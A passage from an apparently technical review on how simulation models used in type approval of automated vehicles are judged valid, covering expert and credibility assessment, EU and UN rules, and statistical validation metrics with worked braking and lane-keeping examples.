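Experts can also doubt the measurement. If the car's recorded rotation has a spike that no car could produce, an engineer will check for a loose sensor before changing the model, whereas a metric would include the spike in the model's error. NASA's standard for models and simulations, which the JRC guidance draws on heavily, recommends that training cover how to recognise unrealistic simulation results.

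The weakness of plots is that experts can compare them without deciding in advance how large an error is acceptable. The way a plot is drawn also affects their judgment. If a 10 cm tall graph shows distances from 0 to 50 m, an error of 0.3 m is 0.6 mm high, about the thickness of a pen line. In a near-collision, that error can determine whether the cars touch. Steimle and colleagues conclude that manual comparison is subjective and usually provides no objective evidence that a result is valid enough to support a safety claim.

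Apparently nobody has published a study that gives several engineers the same plots from driving simulations and counts how often their verdicts on validity agree. Without one, a manufacturer cannot say how much a verdict depends on who gave it.

Ciuffo and colleagues want a proper validation to rest on quantitative methods. They accept plots only as supporting evidence, but find them more credible with confidence intervals, which show how much repeated runs vary.

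Expert judgement is also too slow for large test catalogues. If an expert spent one minute choosing and checking the setup for each of the 120 million cases in Amersbach's reduced catalogue, the work would take about 1,250 years at 1,600 working hours a year. Experts can save most of this effort by approving a model once and reusing it, but then a person or program has to check that every later test stays within the conditions the expert had in mind.

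*A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods* (Freyer and Düser, 2023) describes how a single simulation engineer once built the model, ran it and evaluated the results, and could therefore say quite accurately where it was valid. Now different specialists build the submodels, others connect them, and still others run the result on a computing cluster. Each knows the limits of their own part, but somebody has to prove what the assembled simulation can do. Freyer and Düser call this a major challenge for certification. They add that automatic test runs, started whenever the software changes, produce too many results for anyone to check by hand.

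### Credibility assessment as organised judgement

Credibility assessment keeps the experts but makes them answer a fixed list of questions, document their evidence and let others review it.

*Towards Continuous Simulation Credibility Assessment* (Ahmann, Le and colleagues, 2022) begins with the objection that credibility is merely subjective. It follows the philosopher Claus Beisbart, who argues that people can judge objectively whether a claim deserves belief, since stronger evidence makes it more credible. It also takes up three questions from the engineer William Oberkampf: how to compare the simulation's output with the true value, what to treat as the true value, and what the simulation must achieve for its user to find it credible. Oberkampf thinks the simulation's customer should set that last requirement, and observes that most simulation communities rarely address it.

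Ahmann and colleagues propose three levels for judging validity. The lowest relies on informal methods, usually expert opinion, and the highest on formal metrics. The levels are cumulative, so a team using formal metrics still needs the expert review. The customer decides which level a task needs based on how bad a wrong decision would be, how likely the failure is, and how much the decision depends on the simulation.

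NASA developed the forerunner of such schemes after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the shuttle's final flight, engineers had estimated the damage from a piece of insulating foam by using a model far outside its validity domain. The model had been calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller.

NASA's scale rates eight factors from 0 to 4. Three concern how a team developed the model: the origin of its data, verification and validation. Another three concern its use: the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, and how robust the results are to small changes. The last two are the model's history and the management of the work. The levels for validation, as Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce them, are:

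| Level | Simulation results | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The idea behind the model fits the problem | Whatever reference is available |
| 2 | Most key outputs agree | A sufficiently similar system |
| 3 | All key outputs agree | The real system in a representative environment |
| 4 | All outputs agree | The real system over its full range, in its real environment |

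A vehicle model checked only against the previous generation of the car would probably get no higher than level 2. Proving-ground measurements of the current car could raise it to level 3. The scale does not define "agree", so an assessor needs some other way to decide whether an error of 5% counts as agreement.

An earlier NASA scheme also grades the experts. It assigns level 1 for an engineering degree and level 4 for extensive experience with recommended practice for the particular kind of model.

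How thorough the assessment has to be depends on the model's influence and on the consequences of a mistake. Influence is negligible if ample test data exist for the real system, and highest if the simulation is the only evidence. Consequences range from insignificant to death or permanent disability. A simulated emergency stop for a driverless car, without supporting track tests, would rank highest on both scales. In intermediate cases, the technical authority can decide whether to demand a full assessment.

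### What the EU requires from manufacturers

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval for a fully automated vehicle, which is an authority's certificate that the vehicle type meets the rules. The European Commission's 2022 regulation has a separate part on the credibility of virtual toolchains, the full sets of connected models and programs that produce simulated results.

That part still applies unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly by adding rules for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It also prepared for the approval of such cars in unlimited numbers. The EU still limits other fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

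The JRC guidance explains how a manufacturer can meet the credibility requirements. It is voluntary, and a manufacturer may choose other means. It organises the evidence under four headings:

| Heading | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Management | Versions of software and hardware, staff qualifications, origin of the data, known limitations, and the thresholds by which the company accepted each release |
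| Analysis and description | Intended use, assumptions, connections between models, and how much the approval depends on the simulation |
| Verification | Checks of the code, size of numerical errors, and sensitivity of the results to small changes in the parameters |
| Validation | Comparisons with physical tests, the measures of agreement, and the conditions these comparisons cover |

The manufacturer also submits a simulation handbook, which records the inputs, outputs, interpretation and conclusions of each simulation. The manufacturer has to keep the data needed to repeat the runs for as long as it supports the driving system, so an authority that doubts a result years later could ask for a rerun.

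The guidance accepts expert opinion as input data, alongside documents, test results and operational data. It distinguishes between uninformed guesses, experienced estimates and direct measurements. Less formal sources are not necessarily worse, as long as everyone knows where the figure came from. For example, if an engineer estimates the friction of a wet road from experience, the manufacturer can use that value but has to record that it is an estimate.

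#### What the manufacturer compares with physical tests

Ciuffo and colleagues recommend comparing each model, as well as the complete toolchain, with measurements. A complete simulation can match a test drive because two errors cancel out, for example a brake model that is too weak and a tyre model with too much grip. Comparing each model separately can reveal such errors. It also helps justify using the simulation in conditions the team has not tested, which is usually the reason for having a simulation.

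For the complete toolchain, the guidance suggests three comparisons:

1. The team drives the real car along a route, recreates the same trajectory in the simulation, and compares the raw sensor data.
2. It repeats the replay but compares what the perception software recognised in each.
3. It lets the driving system control the simulated car and compares the whole drive with the real one.

The replays are open-loop tests, so a different steering decision cannot cause a difference in the sensor data. The final comparison is closed-loop, so a single late radar detection can change every later sensor reading.

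The guidance also advises validating a model in scenarios other than those used to calibrate it. Calibration means adjusting the model's parameters until its output matches measurements. A tyre model adjusted to fit one lane change will reproduce that lane change, so the match is weak evidence that the model is accurate for other manoeuvres.

#### Simulating beyond the tested conditions

Manufacturers have to state which conditions their comparisons cover. The guidance calls these conditions the validation domain. This differs from the validity domain, because a model may be accurate at 120 km/h even if nobody has measured the car above 100 km/h.

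The guidance distinguishes cases where the simulations used for approval lie entirely inside the validation domain, partly outside it, or entirely outside it. The further outside they are, the more the manufacturer has to rely on physical reasoning. Ciuffo and colleagues refer here to the domain of physical reality, the conditions in which the physical laws and assumptions behind the model still hold.

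For example, suppose a team has compared the single-track model with a car on dry roads between 40 and 100 km/h. On a gentle bend at 120 km/h, the tyres still respond roughly in proportion to the steering, so the team can reasonably argue for using the model. It cannot argue this for an icy road at 60 km/h, because the tyres may slide even though the speed is within the measured range. A model that only fits a curve to measurements, without any physics, gets the lowest rating because nothing justifies using it outside them.

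Assessing validity depends on expert judgement. An engineer has to know which assumption would fail first, and an assessor has to know enough to challenge the engineer's conclusion.

#### Who sets the threshold

The guidance calls for comparing each measure of agreement with a prescribed threshold but does not supply the thresholds. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to provide meaningful thresholds for every combination of tools, and give this as one reason the regulation relies on credibility assessment.

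In the guidance's lane-detection example, the team checks a camera model by comparing the contrast between lane marking and road surface in real and simulated images. The guidance gives a template for the requirement but leaves the measured quantity, the threshold and the conditions blank. It suggests separate requirements for ideal, average and worst acceptable conditions. For the complete detection system, how closely simulation and reality must agree depends on whether the software only warns the driver, helps to steer, or drives by itself.

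In practice, the manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds, justifies its target level of credibility, and must agree on that level with the authority. The 2026 rules for parking systems require the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's tests and allow it to request additional scenarios. They set no comparable limit on a simulation model's error.

An authority needs people who can tell whether a proposed threshold is too generous. Starting in October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the JRC and Siemens, which sells simulation software, practised applying the framework to a valet parking system. According to Siemens, they worked through every step and summarised the outcome in a handbook. They needed a joint project to interpret the requirements, which suggests that the text alone did not make clear how to apply them.

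This arrangement allows the threshold to fit the case, but two authorities may accept different errors for similar vehicles, and outsiders cannot easily find out why.

Assessors can be more specific when they control the tests. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates car safety for buyers, lets manufacturers use virtual tests to predict how their cars will perform in crash-avoidance scenarios. Manufacturers first have to compare the simulation with physical tests, using an ISO score and defined indicators that Euro NCAP's scripts calculate. Euro NCAP then picks test conditions at random, obtains the manufacturer's simulated data for them, and runs the physical tests itself, so manufacturers cannot tune the model only for the conditions they expect to be checked. This works because Euro NCAP has already laid out the test conditions as a grid, which does not exist for a driverless taxi in a city.

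### The UN rules and a simulation's limits

The UN vehicle forum adopted its rules in June 2026 as two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets common requirements for countries, including those that do not issue type approvals, to write into their own law.

After the June vote on Regulation No. 185, the United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and notified the member countries, which have six months to object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules will take effect in January 2027. Until then, manufacturers in the EU work only with the EU regulation.

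Both texts come from a longer effort to agree on how to assess automated driving. The UN forum published guidelines on safety requirements and test methods in 2024, and a proposal that July turned their advice on virtual testing into draft provisions. The resulting global regulation combines virtual tests, track tests and drives in real traffic, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after launch and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely.

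On 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote, an amendment to the draft proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is close to asking for a validity domain, but a manufacturer could comply without giving numerical limits, for example by noting that a radar model is unsuitable for heavy rain without stating the rainfall at which it fails.

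Simulation also has a role in confirmatory tests, which assessors use to check the manufacturer's claims. An explanation proposed by the European Commission in April 2026, and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow assessors to run these tests virtually, though they should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Assessors would choose the scenarios from the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. If the toolchain cannot reproduce night-time rain, for example, the assessor would need a physical test to check a claim about it.

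Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A guidance and interpretation document that covers the credibility of simulations was under revision in September 2026. In October, a new series of workshops began on applying both the rules and the guidance in practice, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

A separate discussion in May 2026 covered virtual testing in vehicle regulation more widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants wanted to build on the text for automated driving, but they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills that auditors need. The EU leaves most of these matters to the manufacturer and the authority.

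### Four levels, from trends to virtual tests

Companies have similar difficulties internally, where the person who approves a product often cannot judge the simulation. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) proposes a graded scheme. Employees of Bosch, the car-parts maker ZF and the consultancy UNITY wrote it for prostep ivip, an association of manufacturers, software providers and researchers.

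One paper describes an overload calculation for a steering system. The company had the simulation results but ran a physical test anyway, because the simulation had not produced a report stating whether the requirements were met. The paper calls for simulations to give decision-makers an answer as clear as a physical test's, so that they don't have to interpret complicated curves.

Their scheme starts from the purpose of the simulation:

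| Level | Purpose | What the results must be good enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trend behaviour | Comparing early designs | Avoiding a wrong choice between basic alternatives. Unsuitable for verifying or validating the product |
| 2. Quantitative predictions | Choosing the main design values and preparing physical tests | Expecting the first prototypes to pass their tests |
| 3. Design evaluation | Reducing the number of physical tests | Reliable numerical predictions, with statistical evidence for the product's main working range |
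| 4. Virtual product verification and validation | Replacing the physical tests of a requirement | Predictions over the full working range, including the effects of uncertain inputs, with traceable and reproducible data |

A braking model illustrates the levels. At level 1, it may only need to show that larger brake discs shorten the stopping distance. At level 2, it should predict the distance well enough for the team to choose a disc for the prototype. At level 3, the team has compared the predictions with repeated measurements over the usual speeds, loads and road surfaces, and can drop some of the track tests. At level 4, the team has also compared them at the extremes of the working range and calculated how much the distance changes if the friction or the vehicle's weight differs from the assumed value. The team can then do without further track tests for that requirement.

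The scheme comes closest to the idea of a validity domain in the move from level 3 to level 4, where the team has to demonstrate validity over the full working range instead of only the main one. For an automated vehicle, the full working range of a camera model is hard to define, because it includes every combination of light, weather and objects that the vehicle might meet.

Each level sets minimum requirements for four factors: process maturity, staff qualifications, verification, and validation together with the treatment of uncertainty. Under the white paper, each company sets its own requirements for staff and decides how to meet the others.

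The same level can therefore involve very different amounts of work. The white paper compares a car's steering rod with a windscreen wiper arm. Engineers evaluate the strength of both by simulation, so both need level 3. But a broken steering rod can kill people, whereas simple monitoring can detect or prevent most overloads of a wiper. So the validation plan for the steering rod is much more extensive, and engineers have to examine its loads in far more detail.

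In another example, an engineer selects an electric motor for a car window from data sheets. A wrong choice would waste about three weeks and €20,000, and the white paper derives level 2 from that loss. This is less consistent with the rest of the white paper, where the level follows from the purpose of the simulation and the risk affects only the effort. A company that adopts the scheme has to decide which rule to follow, because the two can give different levels.

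Bosch and ZF use their own versions. Bosch rates up to 15 activities on a scale from a (the team did nothing) to d (the recommended maximum). One of them concerns whether the validation conditions cover those of the intended use. Bosch has not so far combined the ratings into a single level, and the decision-maker for the engineering task decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. At ZF, the simulation engineer prepares the assessment, and a board of test, simulation and product experts reviews it before others may use the model to plan a product's validation.

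ZF has also found that one simulation rarely replaces one physical test. A test rig can reveal several kinds of failure at once, including some nobody was looking for, whereas a simulation usually calculates one quantity, such as the fatigue of a shaft. ZF therefore lists the critical failures that a physical test used to cover and makes sure that other evidence covers each one. The same applies to track tests of automated cars. A test meant to check braking might also reveal that road spray blinds a sensor, which a simulation without a spray model would not show.

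### Whether a credibility level can replace a metric

The best argument for credibility levels is that a simulation does not have to be very accurate to be useful. According to prostep ivip, it is more important that users know the error margin, because they can then check whether the error could change the test verdict. A more accurate model may be less useful if its error margin is unknown.

Someone still has to determine the margin by comparing the model with reference data and calculating the difference. Two braking models could both reach level 4 even if one predicts the stopping distance to within 0.2 m and the other to within 2 m, provided that both teams had done the required work and judged the errors acceptable. Both judgements might be right for a truck on an empty motorway, but accepting a 2 m error would probably be wrong for a car that stops in front of a pedestrian, and readers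 could not tell this from the level alone.

Averaging ratings can also hide a problem. The Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which Ciuffo and colleagues present as an alternative to NASA's scale, rates six categories from 0 to 3. A simulation with five ratings of 3 and a 0 for validation averages 2.5, even though nobody has properly compared it with reality. The method therefore reports the lowest and highest ratings along with the average.

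A small error in a comparison metric does not show that the team used the same version of the model for the comparison and the approval, or that the comparison covered the right conditions. In the Columbia case, the model's fit to small test pieces was weak evidence of its accuracy for a much larger one. A credibility review can detect such mistakes, so a manufacturer needs both the review and the metrics.

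Some researchers have tried to include measurements in the assessment itself. *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (Stadler, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that recreates real drives in simulation, so that the virtual vehicle meets the same conditions as the real one. The method uses several metrics to score how similarly the two behave. The scores allow comparisons between scenarios and between simulation setups. An engineer can use them to tell which of two benches is closer to reality, but still has to decide whether that bench is close enough.

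## How a validity metric compares a model with measurements

To calculate a validity metric, an engineer chooses an output that matters for the test, measures it on the real car several times, runs the model under the same conditions, computes the difference and compares it with the acceptance threshold. Two engineers with the same car and model can reach opposite conclusions because each step involves choices.

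### Collecting the reference data

The output should be the quantity that decides the test, or one that directly influences it. If the question is whether a car leaves its lane, the output is the smallest distance between the car's outer edge and the lane marking. For a swerve, it may be the peak lateral acceleration, since simple vehicle models are no longer valid when this gets too high. A model can get the car's body roll quite wrong and still be good enough for both tests.

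Suppose a team drives the same lane change five times at 80 km/h and measures peak lateral accelerations of 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.6 m/s², an average of 3.4. The measurements differ because the wind, tyre temperature and steering vary between runs and because the sensor has errors. If the team had stopped after the first run, a model that predicts 3.1 m/s² would have appeared to match exactly, although it is 0.3 m/s² below the average.

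The model also has to receive the same inputs as the car. In *Digital Twin Validation*, Wild, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2024) point out that comparing outputs is valid only after the inputs have been shown to match closely enough. If the real car drove the lane change at 82 km/h and the simulated car follows the same path at 80 km/h, the simulated lateral acceleration is about 5% too low. At a peak of 3.4 m/s², the difference is 0.17 m/s², which the engineer would wrongly attribute to the model. For a vehicle model, engineers usually prevent this by replaying the recorded speed and steering angle.

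Replaying the steering does not work in a closed loop, because the driving software steers. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes how Volvo Cars staged representative scenarios on a test track and fine-tuned the scenario parameters to align its simulations with them. Such tuning is sound for facts about the run, such as the other car's actual speed. If a team also adjusts the tyre grip until the results agree, it is calibrating the model and needs other runs to validate it.

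### The error of a curve over time

Many outputs are curves, such as the speed during a braking manoeuvre. The commonest metric for them is the root mean square error. With n points in time, model values mᵢ and measured values rᵢ, it is

√( (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − rᵢ)² )

Squaring the errors gives short, large ones more weight than long, small ones. The two braking models described earlier have the same average error, but the root mean square error is 0.3 m/s² for the weak model and 1.5 m/s² for the late one. This distinguishes the models but exaggerates the difference, since the late model's error in stopping distance is only about twice the weak model's.

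*Empirical Simulation Validation* (German Aerospace Center, DLR, 2023) compares a car's simulated and measured paths using two distances from geometry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. It takes the order of the points into account, which matters when a parking car moves back and forth over the same ground. Neither distance measures delay, so both are zero for a simulated car that follows the right path two seconds late, even though it may reach a crossing at the same moment as a truck.

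### Significance tests, and why more data makes every model fail

Statisticians have a standard tool for deciding whether two sets of numbers differ, so engineers have often tried it on models. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its expected random variation:

t = (r̄ − m̄) / √( s_r²/n + s_m²/n )

Here r̄ and m̄ are the averages of the measured and simulated values, s_r and s_m are their standard deviations, and n is the number of runs of each. The model fails if t is above a certain limit, because such a value would be unlikely if the car and the model had the same average.

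Suppose model A produces peaks of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 m/s² for the lane change. Its average is 3.2 m/s², which is 0.2 m/s² too low. The table shows what happens if the team adds runs while the averages and standard deviations stay the same. The last two columns are for a different test, for which the team accepts errors of up to 0.3 m/s².

| Runs of each | t | Verdict of the t-test | 95% confidence interval for the error | Entirely within ±0.3? |
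|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 (limit 2.3) | Model passes | −0.08 to 0.48 | No |
| 20 | 3.4 (limit 2.0) | Model fails | 0.08 to 0.32 | No |
| 50 | 5.3 (limit 2.0) | Model fails | 0.13 to 0.27 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. It passes the t-test with five runs because five are too few to detect an error of 0.2 m/s², and it fails once there are enough. With about 2,700 runs of each, a model would normally fail even with an error of 0.01 m/s², which no driver would notice. Every model differs from reality by some amount, so every model fails with enough runs, and a manufacturer that tests less has a better chance of passing.

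The team accepts the model only when the whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. More data usually narrows the interval, which makes a good model more likely to be accepted. This approach compares only averages, so it can accept a model whose average is right but whose individual results are wrong.

### The area between two distributions

The area validation metric compares all the results at once. Its inventors, Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, described it in the paper *Model Validation and Predictive Capability for the Thermal Challenge Problem*, written for an exercise in which several groups validated the same heat model.

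The engineer first turns each set of results into a cumulative distribution. For any value x, this is the fraction of results at or below x. For the five measured peaks it is 0 below 3.1, jumps to 0.2 at 3.1, to 0.4 at 3.3 and to 0.6 at 3.4, and reaches 1 at 3.6. The simulated peaks give a second staircase. The metric is the area between the two:

d = ∫ | F_model(x) − F_real(x) | dx

When both sets contain the same number of results, the engineer can calculate the area more simply. They sort each set, pair the smallest result with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest and so on, and average the absolute differences between the pairs. For model A these differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the area is 0.2 m/s².

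Because probabilities have no unit, the area has the unit of the output. Ferson and colleagues consider this very important in *Validation of imprecise probability models* (2008), since an engineer knows what 0.2 m/s² means but would struggle to interpret an abstract index. The metric also works with a single measurement and doesn't depend on settings that the analyst chooses. If the model and the measurement each consist of one number, the area is the difference between them.

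The area metric compares sets of results and ignores which simulated result belongs to which measured one. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a weather model that is out of phase with the seasons and predicts summer temperatures in winter. Over a year its distribution of temperatures is exactly right, so the area is zero, although the forecasts are useless. The same can happen in a driving test if a team mixes runs on dry and wet roads. A model that swapped the braking distances for dry and wet roads would still produce the right set of distances overall. Teams therefore have to calculate the area separately for each set of conditions.

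When measurements are grouped by test conditions, each set contains few of them. To combine the sets, Ferson and colleagues replace each measurement with its position in the distribution that the model predicted for its conditions. A braking distance longer than 80% of the predicted ones becomes 0.8. If the model is right, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the conditions. Braking distances and lateral accelerations can therefore be pooled, but the result no longer has a physical unit.

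### Bias and scatter

Model B produces peaks of 2.85, 3.05, 3.4, 3.85 and 3.85 m/s². When these are sorted and paired with the measurements, the differences are 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so model B's area is 0.2, the same as model A's. Model A's peaks are consistently too low, while model B's have exactly the right average but are spread about twice as widely as the measured ones.

The double validation metric, which researchers at Darmstadt developed for models of radar and lidar sensors, reports these errors separately. The bias is the difference between the averages, b = m̄ − r̄. The engineer then shifts the model's results by that amount and calculates the area that is left:

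d_rest = ∫ | F_model(x + b) − F_real(x) | dx

Shifting model A up by 0.2 gives 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. Only the first and fourth values still differ from the measurements, by 0.1 each, so the remaining area is 0.04. Model B has no bias to remove.

| In m/s² | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Area metric | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias | −0.20 | 0 |
| Area after removing the bias | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Part of the area where the model is too low | 0.20 | 0.10 |
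| Part of the area where the model is too high | 0 | 0.10 |

The last two rows instead split the original area by the direction of the error, which matters when an error in one direction is more dangerous than in the other.

Which model is better depends on the test. The real car exceeded 3.5 m/s² in two of its five runs. Model B also exceeds this value in two runs, but model A never does, so a test with A would miss a violation of a 3.5 m/s² limit. If the limit is 3.7 m/s², neither the real car nor A exceeds it, but B does in two runs, which would be false alarms. Engineers can often correct a bias like model A's, for example by fixing the vehicle's mass in the model, or allow for it by adding 0.2 m/s² to every result, but adding a constant does not reduce the spread of model B's results.

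### Uncertain parameters

Some of the difference between model and car may come from the model's input values rather than from the measurements or the equations. If the team knows the car's tyre grip only roughly, for example, it has to run the model over the whole plausible range. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and better measurements could reduce it. They could not reduce the real car's variation from run to run, which is called aleatory uncertainty.

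When a parameter is uncertain, the model predicts a band of staircases, and the area metric counts only the area between the band and the parts of the measured staircase outside it. If the uncertainty in tyre grip can move all of model A's results up or down by 0.1 m/s², the area falls from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s². If it can move them by 0.3 m/s², the measured staircase lies entirely inside the band, and the area is zero.

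The model now looks better because less is known about the car. The calculation is correct, since the measurements no longer contradict the model, but the model's predictions are now so broad that almost no measurement could contradict them. Ferson and colleagues therefore judge a prediction by its precision as well as its accuracy. A team should report the width of the band alongside the area.

Schütt and colleagues describe a method, introduced by Viehof and Winner, in which engineers validate a model and its parameter values separately. A team that finds an error then knows whether to measure the tyres again or improve the equations. The method has worked for vehicle-dynamics models, whose parameters engineers can mostly measure in a workshop.

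### Where the threshold comes from

Whether an area of 0.2 m/s² is acceptable depends on the test. Wild and colleagues cite a systems-engineering handbook for the point that accepting a validation result can require a value judgement. As an illustration, DLR's presentation uses a band of ±1 m/s around the measured speed, but a different test could justify a much narrower or wider one.

The scatter in the real car's measurements sets a checkable lower limit for the threshold. If the team repeated its five lane changes with the same car, the new staircase would not lie exactly on the old one. With bell-shaped scatter as large as in the example, the area between the two staircases would average about 0.14 m/s². With a threshold of 0.1 m/s², the car's second set of measurements would therefore usually fail when compared with its first. For the same reason, an area of 0.2 m/s² from five runs is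 weak evidence against either model. Elster (2024) uses repeated measurements in this way to derive acceptance criteria for radar sensor models.

The test case sets the threshold's upper limit because, as with the contracts, the error must be too small to change the verdict. If the upper limit is below the lower limit, no threshold works, and the team needs more repetitions, better sensors or a test with the real car.

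### From tested points to a domain

A metric value holds only for the measured conditions. To derive a validity domain from values at a few conditions, engineers have to assume how the error behaves between them. They usually use regression, fitting a simple curve to the measured errors and adding a margin for the curve's uncertainty.

Suppose the team tests a vehicle model at 60, 80, 100 and 120 km/h and finds errors in the peak lateral acceleration of 0.10, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.20 m/s². The best straight line through these points rises by 0.014 for every 10 km/h. The margin, known as a prediction interval, is

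t · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

where s measures how far the points lie from the line, t depends on the number of points and the chosen confidence, x is the speed in question and x̄ is the average tested speed. The last term makes the margin grow with the distance from the middle of the tested range. At 95% confidence the results are:

| Speed | Estimated error | Estimate plus margin |
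|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 120 km/h | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 180 km/h | 0.28 | 0.53 |

If the threshold is 0.3 m/s², the validity domain ends at about 105 km/h, even though the measured error at 120 km/h was only 0.20 m/s². With four points, the team cannot rule out that another measurement at that speed would be higher. More tests would shrink the margin and extend the domain without changing the model.

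The same formula predicts an error below 0.3 all the way down to standstill, although nobody tested below 60 km/h. Extrapolation is unreliable because the margin covers random deviations from the straight line but not the possibility that the line itself may bend. If the tyres come near the limit of their grip at 180 km/h, the error could be several times the 0.53 in the table. A sudden change between tested points is less likely but does occur, as the low sun at the loading dock showed.

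The heat-model exercise showed how much depends on such assumptions. The groups had to estimate whether a device would violate a regulatory requirement. *Thermal challenge problem* (Hills, Dowding and Swiler, 2008) reports that the groups differed in their metrics, their treatment of uncertainty and their use of the experimental data. All of them predicted a violation, but their estimated probabilities varied by a factor of ten.

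### Type approval of a lane-keeping system

*Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) contains the most complete application of these methods to a driving function. It describes how a simulation could replace a type-approval test for lane-keeping systems from UN Regulation No. 79, on steering. The certification company TÜV SÜD funded the research.

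In this test, the car follows a curve at constant speed while the driver briefly lets go of the wheel, and it must not touch the lane marking. The researchers had a level 2 prototype and a test bench that combined simulation models with real hardware. They chose the smallest distance between the car's outer edges and either marking as the output. They described each scenario by the speed and the lateral acceleration needed to follow the curve, which went up to 2.5 m/s².

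The researchers kept the scenarios for checking the simulation apart from those for approving the car:

- **Validation scenarios.** They divided the range of speeds and accelerations into a grid and picked 17 cells for which the A7 motorway and the B19 federal road offered long enough curves. They drove these on the road and on the bench, at least twice each and in some cases more than ten times.
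- **Application scenarios.** The virtual car drove digital maps of the same roads at arbitrary speeds, and a program extracted every stretch that met the conditions of the regulation. This gave 62 scenarios, lasting ten seconds on average.

For each validation scenario, the researchers calculated the area between the real and simulated distributions and split it into an optimistic error, where the simulated car stays further from the marking than the real one, and a pessimistic error, where it comes closer. Most optimistic errors were zero, and the largest was 0.04 m. The pessimistic errors were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 m, so the simulated car kept its lane noticeably worse than the real car did.

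They then fitted a linear regression of each kind of error on speed and lateral acceleration, with 95% prediction intervals. For the optimistic errors, the intervals contained all but one of the 17 measured points. That is about what one would expect at 95%, but it is a weak check because they fitted the regression to the same points. For the pessimistic errors, prediction uncertainty added another 0.2 m on average, for a total of 0.3 to 0.5 m.

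Riedmaier and colleagues included the model's error in the pass/fail verdict instead of using it to draw the boundary of a validity domain, because they consider it risky to compare an error with a tolerance and then ignore it if it passes. If the simulated car comes within 0.20 m of the marking and the bound on the optimistic error is 0.05 m, the real car should stay at least 0.15 m away. The car passes if this corrected distance is above zero. One advantage is that no one has to choose a threshold for the model, since the regulation already provides the limit.

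The simulated car passed 30 of the 62 application scenarios. Including the model error changed only one verdict, because the optimistic errors, which could hide a danger, were small. In the 17 validation scenarios, the simulated car passed 10 and the real car 16, counting a scenario as passed if the car passed at least half of its repetitions. A stricter count would have added failures for the real car too. A manufacturer using this bench would have had several false alarms, but the optimistic errors were small where they had been measured.

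That evidence has gaps. The validation scenarios did not cover the edges of the range at low speeds and low lateral accelerations, so the approval relied on extrapolation there. Some scenarios had only two repetitions, which is very few for estimating a distribution. The prediction interval assumes that errors scatter evenly around the fitted plane, but the optimistic errors were mostly zero with a few positive values, so the one larger error may have had too little influence.

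Speed and lateral acceleration may not be enough to describe the scenarios. The simulated car did better in the validation scenarios than in the application scenarios, and Riedmaier and colleagues attribute this to the length of the drives, because the system was not designed for long routes without the driver's help. An error measured on selected curves may therefore differ from the error at the same speed and acceleration in the middle of a long drive. The regression also leaves out the type of road marking, the weather and the light.

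A companion paper, Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues' *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2021), tested the method by comparing the predicted pass and fail verdicts with the actual outcomes. It found that the method identified a systematic error of the simulation across several scenarios. Comparing verdicts is the most important check for an authority because it tests the pass or fail decision as well as the model's fit to the measurements.

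### Comparing whole drives

A smallest distance or a peak acceleration captures little of how a drive unfolded. Two cars can both come within 0.2 m of the marking, one by drifting there slowly and the other by weaving. Stadler and colleagues add multivariate metrics, which compare several quantities together, because a model can reproduce the right speeds and the right gaps but combine them wrongly.

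*Determining the Validity of Simulation Models for the Verification of Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Koopmann et al., 2023) compares sets of complete simulation runs. It divides each run into steps and treats it as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. For example, the states could be ranges of the gap to the car ahead. A gap of 10 to 20 m might shrink to under 10 m in 1% of the steps in one simulation and 5% in another. The second simulation would be more dangerous, even if the average gap were the same in both. The paper uses the Markov assumption to derive a computable distance between two sets of runs.

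The method was developed for comparing models with one another. Its developers say it extends to real drives if every relevant variable is observable and no crucial hidden factor is missing. This condition is hard to meet. For example, whether a gap shrinks may depend on whether the driver ahead is looking at a phone, which no sensor on the test car records. The gap alone then no longer determines the probabilities, and the calculated distance between model and measurements may reflect how many drivers were distracted that day instead of the quality of the model.

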